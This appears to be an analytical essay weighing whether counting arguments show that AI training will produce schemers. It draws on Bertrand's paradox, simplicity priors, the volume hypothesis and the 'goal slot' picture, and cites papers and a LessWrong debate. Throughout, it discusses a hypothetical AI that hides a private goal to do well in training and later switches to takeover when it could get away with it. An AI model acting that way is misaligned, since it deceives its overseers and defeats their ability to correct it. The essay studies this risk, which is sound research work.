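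A book whose cover you haven't seen is either red or not red, so the principle seems to make the probability of red 1/2. But the same reasoning gives 1/2 for green, blue and yellow, and these can't all be right. Keynes proposed using the principle only when there are finitely many alternatives and none can be split further. "Not red" fails this test because it covers many colors. Every continuous quantity fails it too, since any range contains smaller ranges. Keynes suggested cutting a line into a finite number of small segments, but he gave no rule for how many.

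The best-known puzzle about continuous quantities comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who published it in 1888. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Here are three ways to pick one:

1. Start the chord at a corner of the triangle and pick its other end at random on the circle. The chord is longer than a side if it ends on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
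2. Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out from the center. The probability is 1/2.
3. Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls in an inner circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

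Each method spreads probability evenly over something, and nothing in the question favors one of them.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised a simpler version. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. How likely is a cube to have sides of half a foot or less? If we spread probability evenly over the length of the side, the answer is 1/2. But we could describe the cubes by the area of a face, which varies between 0 and 1 square foot. A half-foot cube has a face of 1/4 square foot, so spreading probability evenly over area gives 1/4. Spreading it evenly over volume gives 1/8. Spreading it evenly over the *k*th power of the length gives $(1/2)^k$, so we can get any answer between 0 and 1 by choosing *k*.

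Physicists needed experiments to settle a question of this kind, because the principle of indifference alone could not answer it. Suppose two particles go at random into two boxes. If we count as though each particle had a name, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a box in two of them, so the probability of sharing is 1/2. If we record only how many particles each box contains, there are three arrangements and the probability is 2/3. If two particles can never share a box, the probability is zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow the second way of counting, electrons follow the third, and no known particles follow the first.

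### Is the principle of indifference invalid?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use puzzles like these against the counting argument for schemers. They think going from "there are more schemers" to "training will probably produce one" relies on the principle of indifference, which they consider invalid.

Critics of the principle of indifference aren't impressed by its success with coins and dice, because people make coins and dice to be fair. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, likewise attributes the clear probabilities of dice to their physical design. Even for dice, the principle gives wrong answers if we describe the outcomes differently. If we spread probability evenly over all the angles a falling die can turn to, we should expect it to come to rest balanced on a corner quite often. We could also divide the possibilities into just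 "it happens" and "it doesn't", and conclude that everything has a 50 percent chance.

The corner example is weaker than it looks. Someone who spread probability evenly over the angles at which the die *leaves the hand*, and then worked out the physics, would get about 1/6 for each face. This suggests applying the principle only to the facts that explain the others, as the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes. Whether an AI's goals explain its behavior in this way is a separate question.

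Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference can't justify such a low number, because it removes a reason to expect schemers without giving a reason to expect something else. Their estimate has to depend on the evidence they also cite about how neural networks learn.

Philosophers have tried to save the principle. The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the most influential attempt, arguing that Bertrand's problem has a single right answer. The question doesn't mention the circle's size, position or orientation, so the answer should be the same for observers who disagree about all three. Let *R* be the radius of the circle and *r* a distance from its center. Jaynes showed that the requirements about orientation and size leave only distributions in which

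$$P(\text{midpoint of the chord is within } r \text{ of the center})=\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^q$$

for some positive number *q*. A chord is longer than a side of the triangle when its midpoint is within *R*/2 of the center, so the answer is $(1/2)^q$. Bertrand's second method corresponds to *q* = 1 and the third to *q* = 2, while the first doesn't fit the formula. The requirement about position then makes *q* equal to 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes also threw long straws at a circle on the floor, and the chords they made fitted this result.

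Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same three requirements can also yield 1/3 and 1/4. How we imagine someone choosing the chord determines what counts as moving the circle without changing the problem. Jaynes imagined someone throwing straws. If we instead imagine someone picking a point on the circle and then a direction, the requirement about position leads to different equations. Throwing straws therefore didn't confirm that 1/2 is the right answer to Bertrand's question, because Jaynes's analysis already assumed that the chords came from thrown straws.

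Others defend a weaker principle. Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, constructs a formal logic that makes the principle of indifference precise and consistent. In this logic, the principle implies only that rotating the circle doesn't change the probabilities, so every answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with it. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) argues that the paradox no longer refutes the principle once we specify what is being chosen at random, but its method can produce all three of Bertrand's numbers. Eva, in *Principles of Indifference*, notes that philosophers widely reject the principle, and reformulates it as a rule about which possibilities to be more confident in than others.

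Shackel (2024) covers the dispute at book length in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, and ends by proposing a more general principle that limits where indifference applies. One popular substitute for indifference, called maximizing entropy, is to choose the most spread-out probabilities that fit what we know. Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that it handles the chord problem no better and creates a new paradox.

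Some versions of the principle survive the paradoxes, but they are much weaker than a counting argument needs. Take a simpler case, in which all you know about a number is that it lies between 0 and 1. Swanson's principle places no restriction on its probabilities.

### People and paperclips

Suppose an AI cares about only two things, human welfare and paperclips. It gives welfare a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and paperclips a weight of 1 − *w*. Call the AI human-like if *w* is at least 0.9. What share of these possible AIs are human-like?

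If we spread probability evenly over *w*, the answer is 10 percent.

We could instead draw the AI's values as an arrow on a graph, with welfare along one axis and paperclips along the other. Let *θ* be the angle between the arrow and the welfare axis, so that the two weights are in the ratio $\cos\theta$ to $\sin\theta$. A human-like AI gives welfare at least nine times the weight of paperclips, so its arrow is within about 6.3 degrees of the welfare axis. If we spread probability evenly over the 90 degrees, the share is

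$$\frac{\arctan(1/9)}{\pi/2}\approx 0.07.$$

Or we could use the ratio *w*/(1 − *w*), which tells us how much more the AI cares about welfare than about paperclips. Suppose it could be anything from 1/1,000 to 1,000, and spread probability evenly over its logarithm, so that a ratio between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100. The share is then

$$\frac{3-\log_{10}9}{6}\approx 0.34.$$

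These three descriptions cover nearly the same set of AIs, but the share of human-like ones ranges from 7 to 34 percent. The third figure also depends on the limits we set on the ratio. Limits of 1/10 and 10 would give 2 percent, and limits of one millionth and one million would give 42 percent. With no limits, an even spread is impossible, just as a die with infinitely many faces can't be fair.

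But human values have more than one part. Suppose they have 20, such as friendship, novelty and freedom, and the AI gives each part its own weight against paperclips. The AI is human-like only if all 20 weights are at least 0.9. If the weights are independent, meaning that none of them helps predict the others, the human-like share is the single-weight share raised to the 20th power.

| What we spread probability evenly over | One weight | 20 independent weights | 20 weights set by one shared factor |
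|---|---|---|---|
| The weight *w* | 10% | $10^{-20}$ | 10% |
| The angle *θ* | 7% | about $10^{-23}$ | 7% |
| The logarithm of the ratio | 34% | about $5\times10^{-10}$ | 34% |

The shares in the third column differ by a factor of about 50 trillion, so the exact figure isn't worth arguing over. But they are all tiny because all three methods treat welfare and paperclips alike, which makes a weight of 0.9 or more exactly as likely as a weight of 0.1 or less. A weight can't be both, so each has a probability of at most 1/2. With 20 independent weights, the share is at most $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million, for *any* measure that treats the two alike.

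The last column shows how much the share depends on the weights being independent. Suppose a single factor, such as how thoroughly the AI absorbed its values from human writing, sets all 20 weights. Then an AI that gets one weight right gets them all right, and the share is the same as for one weight.

Even a small chance of a shared factor makes an enormous difference. Someone might be 95 percent sure that the weights are independent and think there is a 5 percent chance that one factor sets them all. Using the first method, the probability of a human-like AI is

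$$0.95\times10^{-20}+0.05\times0.1\approx0.005.$$

That is only half a percent, but it is $5\times10^{17}$ times the figure for independent weights. The number of parts is also a choice. If we had divided human values into 10 parts instead of 20, the first method would have given $10^{-10}$. A claim that human values are a one-in-$10^{20}$ accident therefore depends mostly on how finely someone divided them and how sure they are that the parts vary independently.

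### "All reasonable measures"

Defenders of the counting argument know that it needs a measure. One of them, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, says that AI seems to care about different things than people do "for all measures that seem reasonable". If so, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of these measures we choose.

This reply was at the center of a May 2026 debate on the forum LessWrong, which began with a post that used Bertrand's chord against counting arguments. The post compared measures to map projections. Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on some maps, and in the same way, one kind of goal may look common or rare depending on how we lay out the space of minds. A critic answered that the problem remains, because minds that value human happiness take up a large share of the space in almost none of the possible layouts. The post's author called this "a counting argument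 about counting arguments" and said it was open to the same objections.

The paperclip example gives this answer some support. Suppose we spread probability evenly over $w^k$, as we did with the cubes. The share of human-like AIs is then $1-0.9^k$, which is above half for every whole number *k* from 7 up. So in this infinite family, all but six measures make most AIs human-like. If we spread probability evenly over $(1-w)^k$ instead, the share is $0.1^k$, and every measure in the family makes human-like AIs rare. "Most measures" is therefore as ambiguous as "most goals", since the result depends on which family we choose.

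The critic could fairly reply that nobody would choose the seventh power of *w* except to favor human welfare. In the debate, the critic made a similar point about AIs that want to spend all their time building anime catgirls. There is surely not an even chance that a superintelligence will want this, and the critic was willing to bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 that a goal drawn at random, with shorter descriptions more likely, would be something else. The critic argued that a measure can make such a specific goal likely only if somebody builds a lot of information about that goal into the measure, and that the same is true of human-friendly goals.

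The author agreed that some ways of describing goals look stranger than others, but answered with an example from biology. Among the possible strings of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably almost none would produce one with legs. Most would produce something more like a blob of brain. But animals that smart usually have legs, because evolution selects for them.

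The critic seems right that a measure chosen without regard to human values will usually make them rare, at least if their parts vary independently. But such a measure is reasonable only for someone who knows nothing about where the AI came from. We know that people will build it, probably train it on an enormous amount of human writing, and reject versions that behave badly. A reasonable measure has to account for this, and it may favor human values even if nobody chose it for that reason.

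The critic largely accepted this. To illustrate, the critic used "the first numbers that pop into my head" and gave a random neural network about one chance in $10^{9999}$ of being a friendly superintelligence. Starting from a model trained on human writing raised the estimate to about 20 percent, and further training raised it to perhaps 50 percent. The critic concluded that counting is somewhat informative, but that "almost all the work" lies in understanding the effects of training. By the end of the debate, the author agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the arguments reflect how developers actually train these systems.

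### Do simpler goals deserve more weight?

A simplicity prior deals with infinite lists by giving more probability to goals with shorter descriptions. If the shortest description of a goal *G* is *K*(*G*) bits long, where a bit is a single 0 or 1, then

$$P(G)\propto 2^{-K(G)}.$$

Each extra bit halves the probability, so a goal that takes 20 more bits to describe is about a million times less likely. As long as no complete description is the beginning of a longer one, the weights $2^{-K(G)}$ add up to at most 1, even if there are infinitely many goals.

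The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, calls this argument and the counting argument "two sides of the same coin." Suppose a string of 100 bits specifies an AI's design. One kind of design needs particular values for 40 of the bits and allows any values for the other 60, so $2^{60}$ strings produce it. A more complicated kind needs particular values for 70 bits, so only $2^{30}$ strings produce it. Counting strings therefore favors the simpler kind by a factor of about a billion, as a simplicity prior would.

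Byrnes applies this to goals. The instruction "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than one that ends at "the goal is" and lets whatever random bits come next in the computer's memory complete it. The shorter instruction is simpler, and it leads to a huge variety of goals, such as ones about aardvarks or abacuses.

Another commenter asked what counting adds if we already weight goals by simplicity. Counting without weights can mislead. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Once goals are weighted, though, the number of goals of each kind still affects how likely that kind is. Suppose one good goal takes 20 bits to describe, 2,000 bad goals take 30 bits each, and each extra bit halves a goal's probability. The good goal is then 1,024 times as likely as any particular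 bad one, but the bad goals together are about twice as likely as the good one.

Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. It could mean "short in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things", but then calling a goal simple is just another way of calling it likely. Byrnes adds that a prior based on description length ignores how long a program takes to run. A deceptive AI must track both the truth and its cover story, which takes extra computation. That is some evidence against deception, although Byrnes thinks it might be extremely weak.

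The length of a description also depends on the language we use. For any two general-purpose programming languages *A* and *B*, there is a constant *c* such that

$$|K_A(G)-K_B(G)|\le c$$

for every goal *G*. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Mathematicians call this the invariance theorem, and it is reassuring when *c* is small compared with the descriptions themselves.

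For human values, the constant *c* may not be small. Suppose that in a minimal language, "make paperclips" takes 100 bits and a full statement of human values takes 10,000. A second language might have a built-in 10-bit symbol for human values. Any program that translates the second language into the first must contain the whole 10,000-bit definition, so *c* is about 10,000 too. Human values could therefore be vastly less likely than paperclips in one language and more likely in the other, without contradicting the theorem.

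The second language would look rigged if we had only a bare computer in mind, but a neural network that has read a large share of human writing may well have developed something like a short word for what people care about. Caring about people could then be a fairly simple goal for that network. It would also have a short word for paperclips, so this wouldn't make human values the most likely goal, but their length in a bare computer's language would no longer count so heavily against them. Arguments about simplicity therefore depend on what networks learn, and we have to study networks to find that out.

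### Should we refuse to give a number?

If the measures disagree and we can't choose between them, perhaps we shouldn't assign a probability at all. The LessWrong post leans toward this view, often called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks we can put a number on from uncertainties we can't.

The critic responded with a hypothetical bet. You are certain to survive, and you win a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone else but pay one cent if it does. Refusing would be absurd, but accepting seems to imply that you have a probability in mind after all. The author agreed that the bets people accept imply something about their probabilities, but suggested that someone might reasonably refuse bets at close to even odds and accept more lopsided ones.

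The bet proves less than the critic wanted. If *s* is your probability that people survive, accepting makes sense when

$$s\times \$1{,}000{,}000{,}000>(1-s)\times \$0.01,$$

which is true whenever *s* is above about one in 100 billion. So accepting the bet shows only that your probability is higher than that. You could still decline to say whether it is 10 percent or 90 percent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics of the principle of indifference recommend using a range of probabilities when we are completely ignorant, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1. In the paperclip example with one weight, someone might say that the chance of a human-like AI is between 7 and 34 percent. Giving a range like this is more honest than giving a single number when we have no reason to prefer one measure. But someone who starts with the whole range from 0 to 1 and updates every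 probability in it will never narrow it, however much imperfect evidence comes in, because Bayes' rule leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged unless an observation rules one of them out.

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an online essay from early 2026, makes a more specific case against precise numbers. It compares two ideal reasoners who use different languages. A disaster caused by a deceptive AI has a short description in one language, while a future in which human institutions keep AI safe has a short description in the other. If both reasoners predict all the evidence so far equally well, that evidence doesn't favor either, and their probabilities of disaster can remain far apart. The length of the translation between the two languages limits how far apart they can be, so the essay doesn't conclude that any number is as good as any other.

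A commenter asked whether aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor should refuse to estimate their chances when they see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. The commenter added that we already have a lot of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, and that people who disagree about AI do argue over it. The essay's author replied that the aliens should make an estimate, because they understand how meteors move and can keep measuring this one's path. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself, and the author thinks the evidence so far can fit both sides' views.

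The essay is right that evidence can't settle a dispute between views that predict the same things, but it mostly assumes that the views about AI do. Some of them make different predictions about existing systems, such as whether training tends to find solutions that carry over to new situations. Where the views do agree about everything so far, the essay suggests choosing warning signs in advance that both sides would interpret the same way.

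## Do trained neural networks land where most of the possibilities lie?

People can check which possibility training picks for some simple things that networks learn, though nobody can list an AI's possible goals and do the same for them. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope parody the counting argument for schemers. A network that generalizes (does well on new data) has learned a real pattern and must answer new questions in a fairly specific way, while one that overfits has only memorized its training examples and can answer new questions in any way. By that reasoning, far more networks overfit than generalize, so training should nearly always produce one that overfits.

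Trained neural networks rarely land where most of the possibilities lie. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments don't work for neural networks, whether they predict that a network will memorize its training data or that it will scheme.

### Learning to add from 992 examples

Before the rise of deep learning, many researchers believed the parody's conclusion, assuming that a network with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) than training examples would inevitably overfit. A popular 2006 textbook makes the case with curves. Infinitely many polynomials pass exactly through any ten points, but almost all of them predict an eleventh very poorly.

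Belrose and Pope work out the numbers for a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or $10^8$, possible questions, and 19,999 possible sums. A function, in this case, is a complete answer sheet that gives one sum for every question, right or wrong. The number of possible functions is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx 1.1\times10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

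The training set contained 992 questions. Fixing the answers to those still leaves

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000-992}\approx 2.75\times10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

functions with a perfect training score.

Almost none of these functions can add. The share that gets more than half of the remaining questions right is too small for standard software to calculate, but a rough upper limit is easy to find. Let *N* be the number of remaining questions. A function that gets at least half of them right must be right on some set of *N*/2 questions. There are fewer than $2^N$ such sets, and a function picked at random is right on every question in a given set with probability $(1/19{,}999)^{N/2}$. The share is therefore less than

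$$2^N\times 19{,}999^{-N/2}<10^{-184{,}900{,}000}.$$

Networks trained on 992 examples of addition can generalize to new sums, which we would never see if training picked one of the perfect-scoring functions at random. Wider networks also usually generalize better, whereas the parody implies that they should do worse, since they can represent more functions and most of the additional ones are bad.

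Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an extra reward for doing badly on a set of held-out examples. That change was enough to produce "poisoned" networks, which had nearly perfect scores on their training data but got less than 53 percent right on new data, where guessing would get 50. Ordinary training with SGD, the usual form of gradient descent, produced a network that got 98.5 percent right. The poisoned networks' parameters were usually close to those of the good networks, so ordinary training passed near many bad solutions without ending at one.

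### Functions and settings

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the parody counts functions when it should count programs. In his example, some data points lie on a straight line. Only one straight line passes through them, while infinitely many other functions fit the points and differ elsewhere. But drawing the line takes a shorter program than memorizing the points. As in the example of the 100-bit designs, the shorter program leaves more bits free to vary, so programs that draw the line can outnumber those that memorize the points.

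The same thing can happen with a network's parameters. Take a toy network that computes

$$y=ab\,x+cd\,x^2,$$

where each of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* is −1, 0 or 1. Its only training example requires *y* to be 0 when *x* is 1. Three functions fit: $y=0$, $y=x-x^2$ and $y=x^2-x$. If all three were equally likely, the flat one, $y=0$, would have a one in three chance.

But a term disappears whenever either of its two parameters is 0, which happens in 5 of the 9 cases. So 5 × 5 = 25 settings give the flat function, and only 4 give each of the other two. If you pick at random among the 33 settings that fit, you get the flat function 76 percent of the time. If each term multiplies three parameters instead of two, the share rises to 92 percent. Adding parameters can therefore make simple functions more likely, though this would be unhelpful if the true rule were $y=x-x^2$.

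A count of settings can thus predict that networks will generalize, so the parody doesn't refute every kind of counting. But defending the argument about schemers this way would require counting the settings that produce schemers. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who also criticized counting arguments in 2024, thinks a repaired argument would have to do roughly this, and that counting settings is much harder than counting functions. He doubts that anyone understands neural networks well enough to do it. Hubinger agrees that nobody can yet do the count effectively.

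Critics also doubt that the earlier arguments counted parameter settings. In a talk on deceptive AI, Hubinger had said that there is essentially only one model with exactly its makers' goals built in. That could be true if he was counting goals, but a vast number of parameter settings would produce the same model. Hubinger replied that he had been simplifying for an audience.

Counting parameter settings might even favor honest models. One critic of Carlsmith's report imagined an image generator that first draws a llama internally, then deletes it and draws whatever the user asked for. There are many possible llamas and only one way to leave the llama out, so by a naive count, most image generators secretly draw llamas. But drawing and deleting a llama takes up parameters that could otherwise have almost any value, so fewer settings produce a network that does it. The critic thinks a schemer's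 private goal is like the llama, an unnecessary step on the way to doing well in training.

Hubinger replied that the private goal might serve a purpose. To do well in training, a model needs a way to determine what training rewards. It could store a long description of this, or it could have some long-term goal and infer the rest from its information about the world. The private goal would be useful if the second way takes less machinery. Whether it does seems to be the right question to ask about schemers, and neither side has answered it with measurements.

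In the May 2026 debate about Bertrand's chord, the critic also tried counting parameter settings. The critic argued that some of the possible settings for a language model with a quadrillion layers would make it superintelligent, and that surely only an extremely small fraction of those would make it friendly.

Training routinely produces behavior that very few of the possible parameter settings would produce. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that random parameters would produce a model that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, about once in $10^{360,000,000}$ tries. To predict what training will produce, we need to know which settings do well in training and whether training favors some of them over others.

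### Does guessing work as well as training?

Some researchers think training has no strong favorites. Let *V*(*f*) be the share of all parameter settings that make a network compute the function *f*. Suppose you pick settings at random and keep the first one that fits the training data. If *f* fits the data, you end up with it with probability

$$P(f\mid\text{data})=\frac{V(f)}{\sum_{g\text{ fits}}V(g)}.$$

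The toy network's 76 percent comes from this formula. If real training approximately follows it, the network's structure explains why training favors simple functions, and gradient descent is only a fast way to find settings that fit the training data.

The early results were encouraging. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves roughly like this kind of random sampling. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues tested guessing directly on very simple tasks and found that the resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that settings that generalize well take up much more of the space than settings that fit the training data but generalize badly.

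*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compares two later experiments that reached different conclusions. In 2024, Peleg and Hein found that guessing did worse than SGD, and argued that Chiang's group had got a different result because of how it set up the networks and measured their errors. But Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, since guessing takes too long with more. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used far more data and a technique from the physics of molecules. They found that typical settings that fit the training data often generalize at least as well as those SGD finds.

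Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied networks with between about 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, each either −1 or 1, that learned to recognize handwritten digits or items of clothing. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, in runs of up to 645 hours. The algorithm moves through the possible settings by changing a few parameters at a time, and records how often it reaches each combination of training and test scores. The more often it has reached a combination, the less likely it is to return there. The researchers estimated how many settings produce each combination from the size of the correction needed to visit all combinations equally often.

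These are the results for their basic network on handwritten digits. The middle columns give the share of new digits it recognized correctly.

| Training images | Typical random setting that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Gradient descent finds unusually good settings with 30 images, but with 600, a typical setting that fits is much closer to what gradient descent finds. The gap also mostly shrank for the other networks, though for a deeper network on the same digits it fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6. The experiment supports the view that both the network's structure and the training method matter. It can't show whether the gap would keep shrinking in a language model, which has far more parameters and data.

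There is also new mathematical support for the idea that random choice can work. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that picks at random from all the settings that fit *n* training examples, in a network with *D* layers of *W* units each. Suppose a smaller network, with *d* layers of *w* units, would be enough to explain the data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that the large network's error rate on new examples will, with high probability, be at most about

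$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}.$$

If the small network has 2 layers of 10 units and the large one has 10 layers of 1,000, the top of this fraction is 200,000, although the large network has about nine million parameters. This is again because simple functions leave more room. The ways to build the small network into the large one far outnumber the settings that fit the data but generalize badly. A version of the result holds even if somebody has deliberately corrupted some training answers and the learner has to match those too.

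Nobody could run this learner in practice. The proof is also of little use for a network that is very wide compared with the amount of data, because the fraction then exceeds 1. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails in some simple settings when a network is wide enough compared with its depth, and that gradient descent is then necessary for good generalization. It also proves that the hypothesis holds when the network is deep enough compared with its width.

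Scherlis and Belrose find that networks that overfit sit in smaller regions of similar parameter settings than networks that generalize. They think training probably doesn't pick settings strictly in proportion to volume, but they find it reasonable that training tends to end up in larger regions. Belrose, who co-wrote the essay against counting, has therefore since defended a kind of counting. The two positions are consistent because the essay's parody was about functions, while the later work measures regions of parameters. But the later work does mean that the number of ways to build a network is some evidence about which network training will produce.

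Many studies find that networks with random parameters already tend to compute simple functions. As *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out, this also leaves open how much of that tendency remains after training.

### What do networks find simple?

A preference for simple functions helps only if the function people want is simple in the same sense. Researchers have found such preferences in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which transformers learned the shortest program in a programming language called RASP that fit their training data. It also describes evidence that transformers struggle with functions whose answer depends sensitively on small changes to the input. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), the preference for simplicity is so strong in transformers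 that researchers can construct noisy data from which the networks fail to learn.

Researchers don't agree on what "simple" means here. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks strongly favor functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short computer program can produce them. Belrose is also studying why networks favor "simple" functions, but "would be shocked" if Kolmogorov complexity had anything to do with it.

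Belrose and Pope think that what we know about these preferences is evidence against scheming. A schemer has to reason in several steps from its private goal to good behavior in training. Deep networks work somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which could not easily carry out such a chain. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a schemer has to change its behavior drastically in response to a subtle cue that it could get away with a takeover.

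These arguments are more relevant than the parody because they are about schemers specifically. But language models can give opposite answers to two questions that differ only by the word "not", so they can learn to respond sharply to small cues when training rewards it. Training wouldn't reward a schemer's switch, which would come only after training, so the preference for smooth functions might still count against it. Byrnes adds that a random network can't deceive anyone or plan far ahead, so counting arguments are evidence against those abilities. But the worry is about very powerful AI, and he thinks that assuming such an AI already means assuming that training produced those abilities.

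Belrose and Pope also write that deep learning favors "networks that generalize the way humans want", since otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. One commenter called this misleading because deep learning's built-in tendencies almost certainly have nothing to do with what people want. People have just become fairly good at predicting them. When a network generalizes badly, its developers guess what was missing from the training data, collect more varied examples and try again.

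### The coin at the end of the level

A 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows both the problem and this kind of repair. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to go after the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training games largely fixed the problem.

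The first half of this story is a small version of the red barn example on If Anyone Builds It, since the training games fit two goals and the agent learned the wrong one. Zack Davis, who reviewed Belrose and Pope's essay, draws attention to the second half. Nobody could have known in advance that changing a few games would be enough to teach the agent to get the coin. Astronomically many strange rules would also fit those games but do something bizarre in others. Davis thinks the agent learned to get the coin anyway because the strange rules are more complicated.

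The original mistake was also simple. "Go right" is about the first wrong goal a person would think of on seeing the training levels. Training didn't draw the agent's goal at random from a huge space, and the developers could find the fault by asking which other simple rules fit the data. Listing all the simple rules that fit a language model's training may be much harder, and a person may never think of a rule that is simple for the network.

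The defender of the counting argument who had appealed to all reasonable measures replied to Davis that unwanted ways of generalizing vastly outnumber wanted ones, even if you weight each by how much training favors it. Davis asked why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out everything deep learning already does, such as recognizing images. Language models trained to follow instructions in English even follow them in other languages.

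Davis's argument is stronger for current systems. The defender didn't offer a calculation, and the claim as stated would have led us to expect image classifiers to fail. The claim could still be true of some narrower group of systems or goals, but then someone has to explain what makes that group different.

Carlsmith concedes that the reasoning behind his looser counting argument would have led people to take overfitting seriously, but he doesn't think that would have been a mistake before they had any evidence. He returns to Bob, the man choosing a restaurant, and supposes that Bob's town also has a thousand movie theaters and a hundred golf courses, and that Bob played golf last weekend. Counting would have wrongly predicted a movie, but that error is little evidence about where Bob went for dinner. Carlsmith says that to reassure him, Belrose and Pope would have to name a property that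 training favors and that networks which generalize have but schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it might favor schemers, because they can have very simple goals.

This reply seems right about schemers, but it concedes a lot, because if we need to know what training favors before we can predict anything, the number of goals contributes very little to the prediction. The addition example also shows how badly a count can fail when we don't know what training favors. Someone who gave equal weight to every function that fit the 992 examples would have been wrong by a factor with more than a hundred million digits. An argument that treats every goal compatible with training as equally likely has the same fault, and the fact that nobody can check its answer is no reason to trust it more.

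Byrnes points out that most functions that add correctly in training get new sums wrong, so more examples can rule them out. This doesn't work for a schemer's goals, because even an AI that wanted to "maximize blackness" could see that it should give the right answers in training. Davis had grudgingly rated Belrose and Pope's essay +9 for this part of its argument, but lowered the rating to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment.

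Byrnes's point depends on the AI being able to reason in this way and having some lasting goal to reason from. He says that this is far beyond the CoinRun agents and may not describe today's language models well either. If there were other reasons to rule out such scheming, he would agree that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom. But if an AI did scheme in this way, its developers could not correct it by changing its training environment, as they can correct a CoinRun agent by moving the coin.

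## Do AI systems have goals that can be counted apart from their behaviour?

Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to "maximize blackness" but still gives its trainers the right answers, so its goal is separate from its skill. Arguments that count goals assume some such separation. If an AI's goal is only a short description of its behaviour, there may be no separate goal to count.

### The goal slot

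Carlsmith's report on scheming describes a picture that some writers seem to assume, in which an AI has a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot". In this picture, if you change the contents of the slot, the engine immediately starts working toward the new goal. In the May 2026 debate, the critic who bet against a catgirl-obsessed superintelligence had a similar machine in mind, AIXI with a random string in its "value-function slot". In reply, *counting arguments in ai safety* argued that AIXI is only one way to think about intelligent networks. Counting goals reduces complicated minds to a simpler space, and the proportions in that space may not match the proportions among the minds themselves.

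Belrose and Pope suspect that people who worry about scheming rely on the slot picture without saying so. That picture would let them keep the counting argument for schemers while rejecting the parody about overfitting. They could do this by applying the principle of indifference only to the possibilities that explain the others, as Huemer proposed in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009).

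In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. If "on" and "off" are treated as equally likely, the probability that the lamp is on is 1/2. If the three colors are treated as equally likely, it is 1/3. Huemer says 1/3, because the marble's color explains whether the lamp is on.

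If AIs have goal slots, meaning internal parts that hold a goal and direct behaviour, then the goal explains the behaviour. Huemer's rule would then let us spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. The argument about schemers would survive because it counts goals, but the parody would fail because the answers a network might give to new questions are behaviour.

But even if AIs do have slots, something must have put the goals in them. Huemer treats causes as more basic than their effects, so his rule implies that we should start with the training that produced a goal rather than the goal itself. In another of his examples, scientists create a conscious brain and put it in one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. Huemer puts the chance of pain at 2.5 percent, rather than the one in three we would get by treating pain, pleasure and neither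 as equally likely, because the physical state explains the feeling. In a neural network, the parameters correspond to the physical state, so the rule seems to favor counting parameter settings over counting goals.

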